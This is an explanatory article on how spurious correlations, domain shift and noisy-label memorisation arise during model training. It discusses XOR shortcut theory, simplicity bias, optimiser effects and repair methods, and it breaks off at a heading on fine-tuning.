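# How training stages give a model spurious correlations, poor domain generalisation and damage from noisy labels, and how the cause is traced

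## The three failures, the stages of training, and the measures used

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Developers train it by running it on examples and changing the parameters in many small update steps so that its outputs move closer to the right ones. A trained model can do well on examples like those it learned from and still fail in use. It may depend on a feature that happened to accompany the right answer, which is a spurious correlation. What it learned may hold only for the hospitals or websites that supplied its data, which is poor domain generalisation. Or some of the answers in its training data may have been wrong, which is label noise.

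Most large models are trained in several stages on different data, so tracing a failure also means finding the stage it came from. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) estimate how much each stage contributed to the final model's behaviour. They test the method on spurious correlations, shifts between domains and wrong labels.

### Spurious correlations

A model that has to tell waterbirds from land birds can use the bird's shape or the background, because most photographs of ducks show water and most photographs of sparrows do not. The shape is a core feature, which determines the right answer, including in new settings. The background is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it, since a duck on a lawn is still a waterbird.

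The same problem occurs in text classifiers, which some websites use to find toxic comments. In the training data, toxicity may be correlated with mentions of particular religions or ethnic groups. The classifier can then learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity and flag a harmless remark by someone describing their own faith. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists other such features, including image textures, rare words and clinical rules of thumb in medical data.

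Average accuracy can hide all of this. In a test set of 1,000 images, for example, 950 might show a bird against its usual background and 50 against the other one. The 950 form the majority group, in which the spurious feature (the background) agrees with the label, and the 50 form the minority group, in which it does not. A model that uses only the background gets all 950 right and all 50 wrong, so it scores 95% on average and 0% on the minority group. A model that uses only the bird and is right 90% of the time on either background averages 90%, so it looks worse. But if half of the birds in a new collection appear against the unusual background, the first model's accuracy drops to 50% while the second's stays at 90%.

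The usual measure is therefore worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group of examples. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) defines the groups by combining each label with each value of the spurious feature, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds give four groups. If group g has n_g examples and the model classifies c_g of them correctly, worst-group accuracy is the minimum of c_g / n_g over all g. To use this measure, someone must already suspect the feature and have recorded its value for every test image.

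Trained models are rarely as extreme as the background-only one. On Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports 90.7% average and 64.9% worst-group accuracy for ordinary training when 95% of the training backgrounds match the bird. When all of them match, the figures fall to 74.8% and 46.4%, so a small share of mismatched backgrounds evidently helps a lot. For toxic comments, *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports 92.2% average and 56.0% worst-group accuracy, with groups defined by the identities a comment mentions.

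### Poor domain generalisation

A domain is a source of data, such as one hospital, one camera or one subject area. Domain generalisation means keeping accuracy on domains that were absent from training. A model trained to find tumours in tissue slides from a few hospitals can lose accuracy at hospitals that stain and scan their slides differently. Similarly, a model that predicts star ratings from product reviews may be used on reviews by people whose rating habits were absent from its training data. These habits vary, and one reviewer in the data that Koh and colleagues used gave five stars to a pair of shoes described only as "decent".

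Test data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different one. The measure is the gap between ID and OOD accuracy. In the tumour task, Koh and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy on held-out slides from the training hospitals and 70.3% on slides from a hospital outside the training set, a gap of 22.9 points. These scores are from models that were standard around 2020 and are included to illustrate the measure.

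A gap computed this way can mislead because the new domain may be harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of counting wheat heads in photographs of fields. Farmers in some regions plant wheat more densely, and packed heads are hard to pick out even for a model trained only on dense fields. To separate the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the region, they test two models on the same images. The model trained only on the original regions scored 49.6%, and the one trained on a mixture that included the test regions scored 63.3%, so about 14 points are attributable to the missing regions. The tumour figure comes from the simpler comparison, so some of its 22.9 points could reflect harder slides.

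Not every change of domain lowers a model's performance. Koh and colleagues selected datasets with large performance drops and left out others where they found no appreciable drop, including object recognition for self-driving cars across locations.

Spurious correlations and poor domain generalisation overlap. In the bird example, every group occurs in training and only the proportions change at test time, whereas the new hospital is missing from training. But a domain can also be present in training and very rare. If one hospital's stain happens to correlate with tumours in the training slides, the stain is a spurious feature, and the failure at the next hospital is an example of both problems.

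### Noisy labels and memorisation

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in training data, such as a photograph of a dog labelled "cat" or a glowing review given one star by mistake. The wrong label can be a class, a written answer or a judgement about which of two answers is better.

How label errors arise matters as well as how many there are. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) describes the standard models. Uniform noise replaces each label with a fixed probability δ, and every wrong class is equally likely, so with K classes each wrong class has probability δ/(K − 1). For ten classes and δ = 0.18, a dog keeps its label 82% of the time and receives each of the nine wrong labels 2% of the time. A more general model lets the probabilities depend on the true class, so "cat" can be a more likely error for a dog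 than "truck", but the probabilities are still the same for every dog.

With example-dependent noise, some images of dogs are more likely to be mislabelled than others. Islam and colleagues produce this noise by degrading images and having a pool of classifiers label them. Lowering the contrast hides a dog's fur and snout until it looks like a black cat, and visual noise closes the open top of a handwritten 4 until it looks like a 9. Human annotators' errors tend to be example-dependent, and *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives medical image diagnosis as the standard case. Islam and colleagues also found that two popular methods for learning from noisy labels, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed on some of their datasets in ways that did not appear when fallible raters had produced a similar amount of noise, so the noise rate alone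 is a poor guide to the damage.

Wrong labels can do damage through memorisation, in which a model fits an individual example, including its wrong label, without learning a rule that covers it. The measure is the share of mislabelled training examples on which the model outputs the wrong label it was trained on. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, call this share M and use R for the share on which the model outputs the true label despite being trained on the wrong one. If a model trained with 1,000 mislabelled images gives the wrong training label for 300 of them, the true label for 650 and some other label for 50, then M is 0.30 and R is 0.65.

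M can overstate memorisation in two ways. First, a model can match wrong labels by chance. One that guesses at random among ten classes has an M of about 0.1 but has memorised nothing. Baygorrea and Gomes correct for this by estimating M_chance, the value M would take if the predictions did not depend on which examples had wrong labels, and computing (M − M_chance)/(1 − M_chance), which is zero for random guessing. Second, the noise may depend on the example. If annotators label most low-contrast dogs as cats, a model can learn that rule and reproduce the wrong labels without memorising any single image. M is therefore easiest to interpret under uniform noise. Computing it requires the true labels, so researchers usually corrupt a clean dataset on purpose.

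### The usual order of development

*Controllable AI* (2026) describes training a language model as a sequence of optimisation problems, each with its own data and its own loss, the quantity that training reduces. Each stage starts from the previous stage's checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's parameters.

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that comes next in the text. That token serves as the label, so nobody has to label the text by hand. Many developers then add a mid-training stage, which uses the same loss on a smaller and more carefully chosen collection of text.

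Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token prediction on demonstrations, each a prompt with a suitable response. Developers commonly compute the loss only on the response. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for the later stages, masked user messages, system messages and tool outputs, leaving 27.0 billion of its 44.5 billion SFT tokens to contribute to the loss.

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. Developers can fit a reward model to these judgements and then train the language model to score highly on it. Alternatively, they can use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). DPO raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one.

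In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes answers and a program checks them against an answer key or a set of tests. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the model produces a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer's weight in the update is its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight answers match the key, those two get +0.75 and the other six get −0.25, and the update makes the matching answers more probable.

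Olmo 3 is a family of language models whose developers released the data for every stage, so it shows the proportions well. The last column gives the form a wrong label takes at each stage.

| Stage | Data for Olmo 3 Think | A wrong label is |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | up to 5.9 trillion tokens, including web text and academic PDFs | mistaken or false text |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens selected for code, mathematics and general knowledge | the same, or a faulty worked solution |
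| SFT | about 2.3 million prompts with responses | a demonstration with a wrong answer |
| Preference training (DPO) | 200,000 pairs of responses | a pair marked the wrong way round |
| RLVR | about 105,000 prompts, some of them scored by another language model | a wrong answer key or a faulty test |

Labelling errors can easily get into the preference pairs. Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred response in each pair from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model of the same family, so any pair in which the small model answered better is mislabelled.

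This order is a convention, and some developers depart from it. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team trained five specialist copies by reinforcement learning, merged their parameters into one model and then applied SFT. *Rufus-Air* runs SFT, then six stages of reinforcement learning, and finally preference-based training. Ettinger and colleagues observe that most open reasoning models before theirs used only some of SFT, DPO and RLVR. Image classifiers typically go through fewer stages, with pretraining on a large general collection followed by fine-tuning on labelled images for the task.

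### What it means for a stage to introduce a failure

A stage is a part of training that someone has defined, either a part of the pipeline, like pretraining, or any block of update steps that an investigator chooses to study. Zhang and colleagues, for example, cut a training run on toxic comments into ten blocks and treated each as a stage. A phase is a period within one run in which learning behaves in a characteristic way, and observers identify it by measurement. Baygorrea and Gomes, for instance, define a memorisation phase that begins when M, having passed its lowest point, reaches 10% and ends when it reaches 90%. Papers use these terms loosely, and *OLMo-Detect* calls SFT, DPO and RLVR "phases".

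A stage introduced a failure if the final model would not show that failure had the developers skipped the stage's updates and carried out the rest of the training. This is a claim about a model that may never have been trained. Zhang and colleagues define it formally and give a way to estimate the answer without retraining. The effect is often a matter of degree. If a finished bird classifier gets 40% of the minority group right, and the same pipeline without one round of fine-tuning would have produced a model that gets 70% right, that round lowered accuracy on that group by 30 percentage points.

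More than one stage can count as having introduced a failure. Pretraining may have made water very easy for the model to detect, and fine-tuning on one-sided photographs may then have taught the model to use water to choose its answer. Skipping either stage removes the failure, so both introduced it. But if the model is fine-tuned twice in a row on the same one-sided photographs, skipping one round doesn't remove the failure, because the other round is enough to cause it. The test then doesn't count either round on its own as having introduced the failure.

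The cause usually lies in the data. Zhang and colleagues name data quality as a main reason why a stage does harm. When they mislabelled a small part of a set of handwritten digits, the update steps that processed those images had a negative estimated effect on the final model. Whether the model learns what is in the data also depends on the stage. In the same digit task, cutting the learning rate (the size of each update) to a tenth partway through training shrank the estimated effect of the later steps, and so did lowering the momentum, which carries earlier updates forward. This experiment used a small network on an easy task. The training objective matters too. In pretraining, the model must learn to predict a false statement on a web page, but the same statement in a user's message adds nothing to the loss in SFT if the developers have masked the user's side of the conversation.

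## Why spurious features are learned first

Gradient descent, which trains nearly all neural networks, repeatedly changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest at that moment. The network therefore tends to learn features that lower the loss straight away before features that help only after several parameters have changed together. Researchers call this preference for simpler features simplicity bias. When the spurious feature is the simpler one, the network learns it first and then learns the core feature more slowly than it otherwise would.

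### A shortcut around XOR

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that this happens in a small artificial task. Each input is a list of d numbers, x₁ to x_d, each +1 or −1. The label is the XOR ("exclusive or") of x₁ and x₂, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal. Together these two numbers are the core feature. The third number, x₃, is a spurious feature that agrees with the label with probability 1 − λ, where λ is the share of examples in the minority group. The remaining numbers are random.

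The spurious feature x₃ is easier to learn because it predicts the label by itself. Among inputs with x₁ = +1, half have the label +1 and half have −1, and the same is true for x₂. x₁ and x₂ predict the label only in combination, so changing the weight on x₁ doesn't reduce the loss unless the weight on x₂ already has a suitable value.

The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs, sets the sum to zero if it is negative (the ReLU function) and multiplies the result by an output weight. The network's output is the average over all neurons, and its sign is the predicted label. All weights start at small random values. LaBonte and Muthukumar train both layers by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a fresh batch of examples, and divide training into three phases.

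In the first and shortest phase, every neuron's weight on x₃ takes the same sign as its output weight. A neuron with a positive output weight pushes the prediction towards +1 whenever it is active. If its weight on x₃ is positive, the neuron is more active when x₃ = +1. The label is usually +1 as well, so the updates increase the weight on x₃. If that weight is negative, the neuron is more active on inputs labelled −1 and pushes their predictions the wrong way, so the updates raise the weight until it passes zero.

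The weights on x₃ then grow exponentially, because each step adds a constant plus an amount proportional to the weight's current size. The weights on the core feature grow the same way, but their constant is smaller by a factor of about √d, or 100 for inputs of 10,000 numbers. Nothing slows the core feature's growth yet, but its weights are still much smaller than those on x₃ at the end of this second phase, so the network's predictions follow x₃ on almost every input.

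The third phase takes up most of the training. The weights on x₃ keep growing, but increasingly slowly, while the weights on the core feature hardly grow.

By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − d^(−C) for some positive constant C, the network at the end of training has accuracy of at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority group and at most d^(−C) on the minority group. When d is large, it therefore gets nearly every majority example right and nearly every minority example wrong, so it does much worse than guessing on the minority group. By then it has seen roughly enough examples to have learned XOR if x₃ had carried no information.

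The theorem has conditions on the learning rate, the number of neurons, the starting weights and the batch size. The most restrictive condition is that λ must shrink faster than 1/log d, so the minority group must become vanishingly rare as the inputs get longer. LaBonte and Muthukumar need this condition only for the third phase. Their analysis of the first two phases also covers a fixed λ below one half.

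### Why confident examples stop contributing

The slowdown in the third phase comes from the logistic loss, the standard loss for choosing between two classes. For an example with label y and network output f(x), the margin is γ = y·f(x), which is positive if the prediction is right and large if it is also confident. Up to a constant factor, the loss is log(1 + e^(−γ)), and its derivative with respect to γ is −1/(1 + e^γ). The factor 1/(1 + e^γ) therefore scales each example's contribution to an update. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.05 at 3 and about 0.95 at −3.

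Once the network relies on the spurious feature, it classifies the majority examples correctly by large margins, so they contribute very little to the gradient. These examples also contain the core feature, but they now do little to strengthen the network's use of it. The minority examples have negative margins and nearly full weight in the gradient, but there are few of them.

Suppose a training set has 950 majority and 50 minority examples, so λ = 0.05. The table gives the summed multipliers before training and after the network has learned the spurious feature, when the margins are +2.94 for the majority and −2.94 for the minority.

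| | Before training | Spurious feature learned |
|---|---|---|
| Total for 950 majority examples | 475 | 47.5 |
| Total for 50 minority examples | 25 | 47.5 |
| Push on the spurious feature (difference) | 450 | 0 |
| Push on the core feature (sum) | 500 | 95 |

The two groups push the spurious feature in opposite directions because it agrees with the label in one and disagrees in the other. The feature stops growing when these pushes balance, at a margin of log((1 − λ)/λ). Both groups push the core feature in the same direction, but by then their combined push has fallen to 19% of its initial strength. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) derive the general formula for this fraction, 4λ(1 − λ), in *Complexity Matters*, assuming that one part of the network has learned the spurious feature and the rest has learned nothing yet. For a minority group of 1%, the fraction is about 4%.

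This also explains the condition on λ. When λ shrinks quickly enough with d, the balance point is too far away for training to reach, so the margins keep growing and the push on the core feature keeps shrinking.

### When the minority group keeps its size

Real datasets usually have some fixed share of minority examples, and the evidence for that case is more encouraging but less complete. LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated networks of ten neurons with inputs of 100 numbers and found that the core feature stayed suppressed at λ = 0.1. At larger values, the weights on x₃ grew past the balance point and then shrank, and several neurons learned the core feature after about 500 steps. The network ended up with some neurons that responded to the core feature and others that responded to the spurious one, which it never fully lost.

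They also calculate how long the core feature takes to overtake the spurious one in a single idealised neuron. The time is proportional to 1/(2λ(1 − λ)γ*) times a logarithm that depends on the starting weights, where γ* is the margin at the balance point. If the core weight starts at 0.01, reducing the minority group from 25% to 1% makes the overtaking time about five times as long. There is still no proof for a whole network, and LaBonte and Muthukumar call their evidence preliminary.

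Qiu and colleagues observed much the same with harder features, including parities, which multiply several ±1 inputs together (XOR is a parity of two inputs, with the sign reversed). Even when the spurious feature agreed with the label 99% of the time, their networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly if they had an unlimited supply of new examples. With a limited dataset, learning the core feature more slowly led to worse final performance. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning.

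### What counts as simple

In the XOR task, one feature is obviously simpler because it depends on a single input, while the other depends on two. It is harder to say why a lake in a photograph should be a simpler feature than a duck.

One explanation uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much an update on one example changes the network's output on another. The kernel K(x, x′) is the inner product of the gradients of the network's outputs for x and x′ with respect to its parameters. In very wide networks the kernel stays almost constant during training, so researchers can calculate how fast the network learns. They split the training error into components along the kernel's eigenvectors (or eigenfunctions, when the data form a continuous distribution). With a squared-error loss, the component with eigenvalue κ shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηκt), where η is the learning rate and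 t is time. By the time a component with eigenvalue 1 has fallen to 61% of its starting size, one with eigenvalue 10 has fallen below 1%.

On this account, a simple feature is one that aligns with the leading eigenfunctions. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, derive this for linear networks and clustered data. A feature that identifies a larger cluster has a larger eigenvalue, so a background shared by most of the waterbirds has a large eigenvalue. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses a different model of the data and similarly finds that the network learns the spurious feature faster early in training.

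Lim and colleagues then tested the idea on ResNet-18, a common image classifier. On Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is the label and gender is a spurious feature, the leading eigenvectors matched a "shortcut" labelling better than they matched the true labels. However, they had chosen the shortcut labelling by looking at what trained networks predicted, so this result does not show that the kernel could have been used to identify the spurious feature in advance. In a second test that avoids this problem, they added a patch to the corner of images of handwritten digits. Enlarging the patch improved its match with the leading eigenvectors, as the theory predicts.

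The kernel account explains the order of learning better than it explains suppression. With a fixed kernel and squared error, each component of the error shrinks independently at its own rate, so learning the background does not delay learning the bird. Such a delay depends on the logistic loss.

Another explanation measures simplicity by description length. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats a network as if it were choosing the shortest encoding of the training labels. The encoding consists of a rule and the corrections for the rule's errors. The rule's description has a fixed length, but the corrections take more bits as the number of examples, N, grows. A simple spurious rule therefore gives the shortest encoding for a small dataset, and a complex core rule gives the shortest once N is large enough.

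Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bird's shape takes 2,860 more bits to describe than the background and predicts the label perfectly. If the background is wrong for 5% of the birds, correcting it takes about 0.29 bits per label, so the shape gives the shorter total description after about 10,000 examples. If the background is wrong for only 1%, the correction takes 0.08 bits per label, and this happens after about 35,000 examples.

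Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits, where the digit's shape determined the label and its colour was spurious. They estimated the description length of each feature from how quickly a network learned it when no other feature was informative. They then trained networks on datasets of different sizes and recorded the sizes at which the networks began to rely on a different feature. The predicted and observed sizes correlated at 0.976. However, the networks changed over gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden switch.

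More data did not always help. Every image also had a watermark that revealed its source, and in one set of experiments the watermarks were complex but very predictive. With enough examples, the networks switched from using the digit's shape to using the watermarks, which would be useless on images from a new source. Description length therefore predicts a switch from spurious to core features only when the core feature is the best predictor in the training data. This prediction is also about networks trained on different amounts of data, whereas the XOR theorem is about one network over time.

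### How the optimiser matters

Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, can change which feature a model learns first. An update to a layer's weights combines several patterns of different strengths. SGD leaves the strengths as they are, so the strongest pattern grows first. Muon, a newer optimiser used for the language model DeepSeek-V4, makes all the patterns equally strong. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares gradient descent with a simplified Muon in linear networks. A pattern with a quarter of another's strength takes four times as long to learn as the stronger one under gradient descent, but half as long under the simplified Muon.

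Dragutinović and colleagues found that either Muon or SGD can be more accurate when a spurious feature is removed, depending on how strong the feature was in training, even though Muon does not wait to learn a strong spurious feature before learning the rest. They added one pixel to each handwritten digit, at a position that indicated the label, and tested the networks on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached the higher accuracy. It relied for a long time on the digit's shape, which was the stronger pattern, before using the pixel, while Muon learned both together. When the pixel was bright, SGD learned the pixel first and Muon did better. The same reversal appeared when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel and the test images had it in a misleading position. These results are for the best checkpoint of each run, which a developer who didn't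 know about the pixel could not identify.

The result helps explain why findings about Adam, a widely used optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter, seem to conflict. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports a test in which digits had a coloured patch in the corner during training and the patch colours were swapped at test time. A network trained with Adam scored 86%, against 66.6% for one trained with SGD. But Dragutinović and colleagues found that Adam could also do worse than SGD in their pixel task. The findings probably differ because the coloured patch was a strong feature, and SGD does badly in that situation.

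So SGD favours whichever feature gives the strongest signal, and this is not always the spurious one. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tried to use this preference by blocking the strongest patterns in successive rounds of training. Networks from later rounds contained more information about the harder feature, but combining them worked no better on new kinds of data than combining networks trained independently. These experiments are all small, and none shows how the choice of optimiser affects spurious features in a large language model.

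### What two repair methods assume

Developers often don't know which training examples belong to the minority group. *Just Train Twice* (2021) proposes training a first model, then training a second with extra weight on the training examples the first got wrong. These errors serve as a guess at the minority group, as *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) explains. If the first model uses only the background, its errors on the 1,000 examples above are the 50 in the minority group. Counting each of them 19 times balances the groups, so the background no longer predicts the label.

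The method depends on the first model learning the spurious feature before the core feature, and on stopping its training at the right time. The XOR result supports both assumptions within limits. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that the first model has to train at least until the end of the second phase, because before then its errors may have little to do with the minority group. If the minority group has a fixed size, training also has to stop before the model learns the core feature and classifies the minority examples correctly. Mislabelled examples are a further complication because they also count as errors until the model memorises them.

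In some of the tasks Qiu and colleagues tested, the features were built up in steps, with each step making the next one easier, and the networks learned the spurious and core features at the same time. The overlap between the examples the method picked out and the true minority group (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) never reached 0.5, and the extra weighting did not improve worst-group accuracy. The method found the minority group well when the spurious feature was much simpler than the core feature. Qiu and colleagues argue that nearly all the popular benchmarks are of this kind, so good results on them may overstate how well the method works elsewhere.

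Last-layer retraining instead assumes that the network has learned the core feature but gives it too little weight in its final layer. Developers keep all the earlier layers and train a new final layer on held-out data. In the best-known version, Deep Feature Reweighting, these data contain equal numbers of examples from every group.

The simulations with a larger, fixed λ support this assumption. Separate neurons carried the two features, so a new final layer could raise the weights on one set and lower those on the other. Qiu and colleagues confirmed that retraining does this in their networks. The theorem, however, is evidence against the assumption, because when the minority group is vanishingly rare, the hidden layer has barely learned the core feature and a new final layer has little to use.

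Last-layer retraining also depends on the balance of the held-out data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated reports that it helps even when the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training data. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples in both sets from 0.05 to 1. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did harm when the held-out set was less balanced. On Waterbirds and on the toxic comments, its worst-group accuracy closely followed that of a whole network trained on data with the same ratio. The benefit therefore comes mainly from the balance of the groups, and retraining the last layer obtains it with little compute.

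These benchmark results do not directly test the XOR theory, which begins with small random weights. Hill and colleagues began with networks pretrained on large collections of images or text, which may already have both the core and spurious features before fine-tuning. The core features that retraining recovers could come from pretraining, even if fine-tuning would have been too slow to learn them.

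## How models come to memorise wrong labels

A network usually learns the rule that most labels follow before it memorises the wrong labels, so wrong labels do their damage later in training. Most photographs of dogs in a dataset have the right label, so a network can lower its loss a lot by learning what dogs look like. To fit one dog labelled "cat", it has to learn something peculiar to that photograph. Early in training, the network therefore usually classifies the mislabelled dog as a dog. Later it fits the wrong labels one by one.

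*ChronoSelect* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) credits Arpit and colleagues (2017) with showing that networks learn simple patterns from correctly labelled data before they fit the wrong labels. Liu and colleagues (2020) confirmed this and used it to justify stopping training early.

### The two phases in measurements

Baygorrea and Gomes gave a fixed share of 60,000 images of handwritten digits a random wrong label, then trained a small network with two hidden layers on all the images for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. The table shows averages over ten runs at each noise rate, the share of images with wrong labels.

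| Wrong labels | Mislabelled images given their true label at epoch 5 | Best test accuracy | Epoch of best accuracy | Epoch when M reached 10% | Test accuracy after 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 11.0 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 12.0 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 11.8 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 10.3 | 20.0% |

At epoch 5, the network reproduced the wrong training label for at most 3% of the mislabelled images. It could find the rule even with 80% wrong labels because the errors were spread over nine classes. Images of a 7 kept the correct label 20% of the time and received each wrong label about 9% of the time, so "7" was still their most common label. By the end of training, the network reproduced 96% to 98% of the wrong labels, and its accuracy on new digits had fallen to within six percentage points of the share of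 correct labels in the training set. The results were similar for images of clothing and with SGD in place of Adam.

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found the same order in small language models they trained from scratch on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers. They replaced the sum in 5% of the additions with a number wrong in every digit, as in 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By step 4,000, a model gave the correct first digit for nearly all of these additions, although it had seen only wrong answers to them. After step 5,000, it began to give the wrong answers and eventually reproduced nearly all of them.

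Unlike the digit classifier, this model stayed almost perfectly accurate on new additions, and the low noise level is one likely reason. Du and colleagues got similar results with 2% and 10% wrong answers, but they expect accuracy on new problems to fall sharply at higher rates.

### Why correct labels come first

Only correct labels push the network in a shared direction. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this in a two-layer network that separates two classes. Each input contains a signal, the core feature that is the same for every member of its class, and random details that no other training input shares.

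Suppose 800 of 1,000 examples have correct labels and 200 have wrong ones. Before training, every margin is about zero, so the logistic loss multiplies each example's gradient by about 0.5. The correct labels push the network to use the signal with a total strength of 400, and the wrong labels push against it with a strength of 100, leaving a net push of 300. Details that appear in a single example get a push of only 0.5. With more than two classes and uniform noise, the wrong labels oppose the signal even less because they push towards different classes.

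The network's use of the signal stops growing for the same reason as its use of a spurious feature, with the mislabelled examples taking the place of the minority group. If the network uses only the signal, the total push from the 800 correctly labelled examples balances that from the 200 mislabelled ones at a margin of about 1.39, where 800 × 0.2 = 200 × 0.8. After that, the network can lower its loss on the wrong labels only by using the details of individual examples. Each mislabelled example pushes it to do so four times as hard as each correctly labelled one.

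Han and colleagues prove that, at the end of the first phase, the network predicts the true class of every training example, including the mislabelled ones. By the time the training loss is close to zero, the network has fitted a fixed share of the wrong labels. Its test error is then at least half the rate of flipped labels, so flipping 20% of the labels in each class leads to at least 10% test error.

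The proof covers only randomly flipped labels, and it requires the signal to be strong enough that n‖μ‖²/(σ²d) exceeds some constant, where n is the number of examples, ‖μ‖ is the length of the signal, d is the number of random values in each input and σ is their standard deviation. It also assumes that new inputs contain some of the random details from the training inputs, which is why memorising those details causes errors on new inputs.

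Han and colleagues saw the same two phases when they trained a standard image classifier on photographs of aeroplanes and cars with 20% of the labels flipped. Its predictions for mislabelled photographs depended on wings and the outlines of cars early in training, and on scattered parts of the background later.

### The rule can survive memorisation

A network that reproduces a wrong answer may still compute the right one internally. Du and colleagues tested this by converting the output of each layer in their four-layer addition model directly into an answer. For additions with memorised wrong answers, the third layer gave the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the memorised digit about 10% of the time. The last layer gave the correct digit about 0% of the time and the memorised digit about 100% of the time, so the model replaced the correct answer with the memorised one in that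 layer.

They then replaced the neuron activations in the finished model with those from a checkpoint saved before memorisation. The model lost much of its ability to reproduce the wrong answers, while its accuracy on new additions reached 100%. Memorisation had changed individual neurons only narrowly. For 3536 + 4028, which the model had memorised as 6108, the activation of the most influential neuron had fallen from 2.07 to 0.18, but the neuron's response to other sums kept its overall pattern.

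A network can learn the rule despite much more noise than this. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. When networks learn this task, their weights rise and fall in regular waves. After training with 80% of the answers wrong, the networks did badly on new pairs of numbers. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each neuron's weights, accuracy on new pairs became nearly perfect.

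This repair requires knowing in advance that the rule takes the form of waves. Selecting whole neurons doesn't require this knowledge, but it helped much less. The rule and the memorised answers therefore seem to be spread across many of the same neurons, which makes it hard to remove one without the other.

### When the usual order breaks down

In the modular addition experiments, Liu and Lu used full-batch training, in which every update uses the whole training set. Accuracy rose earlier on the wrong labels than on the correct ones with all four optimisers they tried, and the gap was larger when fewer labels were wrong.

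Their explanation compares how much the loss falls per example in each group. Let G_c and G_n be the summed gradients of the correctly labelled and mislabelled examples, and N_c and N_n the number of examples in each group. A small update lowers the average loss on the correct labels by an amount proportional to G_c·(G_c + G_n)/N_c, and the average loss on the wrong labels by an amount proportional to G_n·(G_c + G_n)/N_n.

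In an invented example with 950 correct and 50 wrong labels, G_c·G_c = 100, G_n·G_n = 20 and G_c·G_n = −10. The model makes more total progress on the correct labels (90 against 10), but more progress per label on the wrong ones (0.20 against 0.09). In full-batch training, every update includes the same wrong labels, so this advantage accumulates. Small batches contain different wrong labels each time, so an update that helps the model memorise those in one batch does little for those in the next.

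Full-batch training cannot be the whole explanation, because Han and colleagues also used it in their proof and found that the network learned correct labels first. The task probably matters too. In modular addition, neither number alone predicts the sum, much as neither input predicts the label in the XOR task, so the correctly labelled examples share no simple feature for the network to learn. The networks fitted the whole training set and became accurate on new pairs only much later, a delay known as grokking.

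Liu and Lu also report the reversed order on handwritten digits, but chance explains those figures. After one epoch with 5% wrong labels, their network gave the wrong training label for 10.9% of the mislabelled images and the right label for 2.9% of the correctly labelled ones. A network that is right 2.9% of the time gives a wrong digit 97.1% of the time. Because there are nine wrong digits, a random wrong label would match the network's answer in one ninth of those cases, or 10.8% of the time overall, even if the network had memorised nothing. By the second epoch, accuracy on the correctly labelled images had risen to 46%.

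The first phase also differs when the errors follow a rule, because in that phase a network learns whatever regularity the labels contain, whether or not it is true. Baygorrea and Gomes relabelled 40% of the images of each digit as the next digit, so that many 3s became 4s. After one epoch, the network gave the wrong training label for 21% of the relabelled images, close to the chance level of 19%. It had started to classify some 3s as 4s whether or not those images were mislabelled. When every image had a random wrong label, the network learned which digit each image was *not*, and its final accuracy on new images was 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing.

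### Wrong labels in supervised fine-tuning

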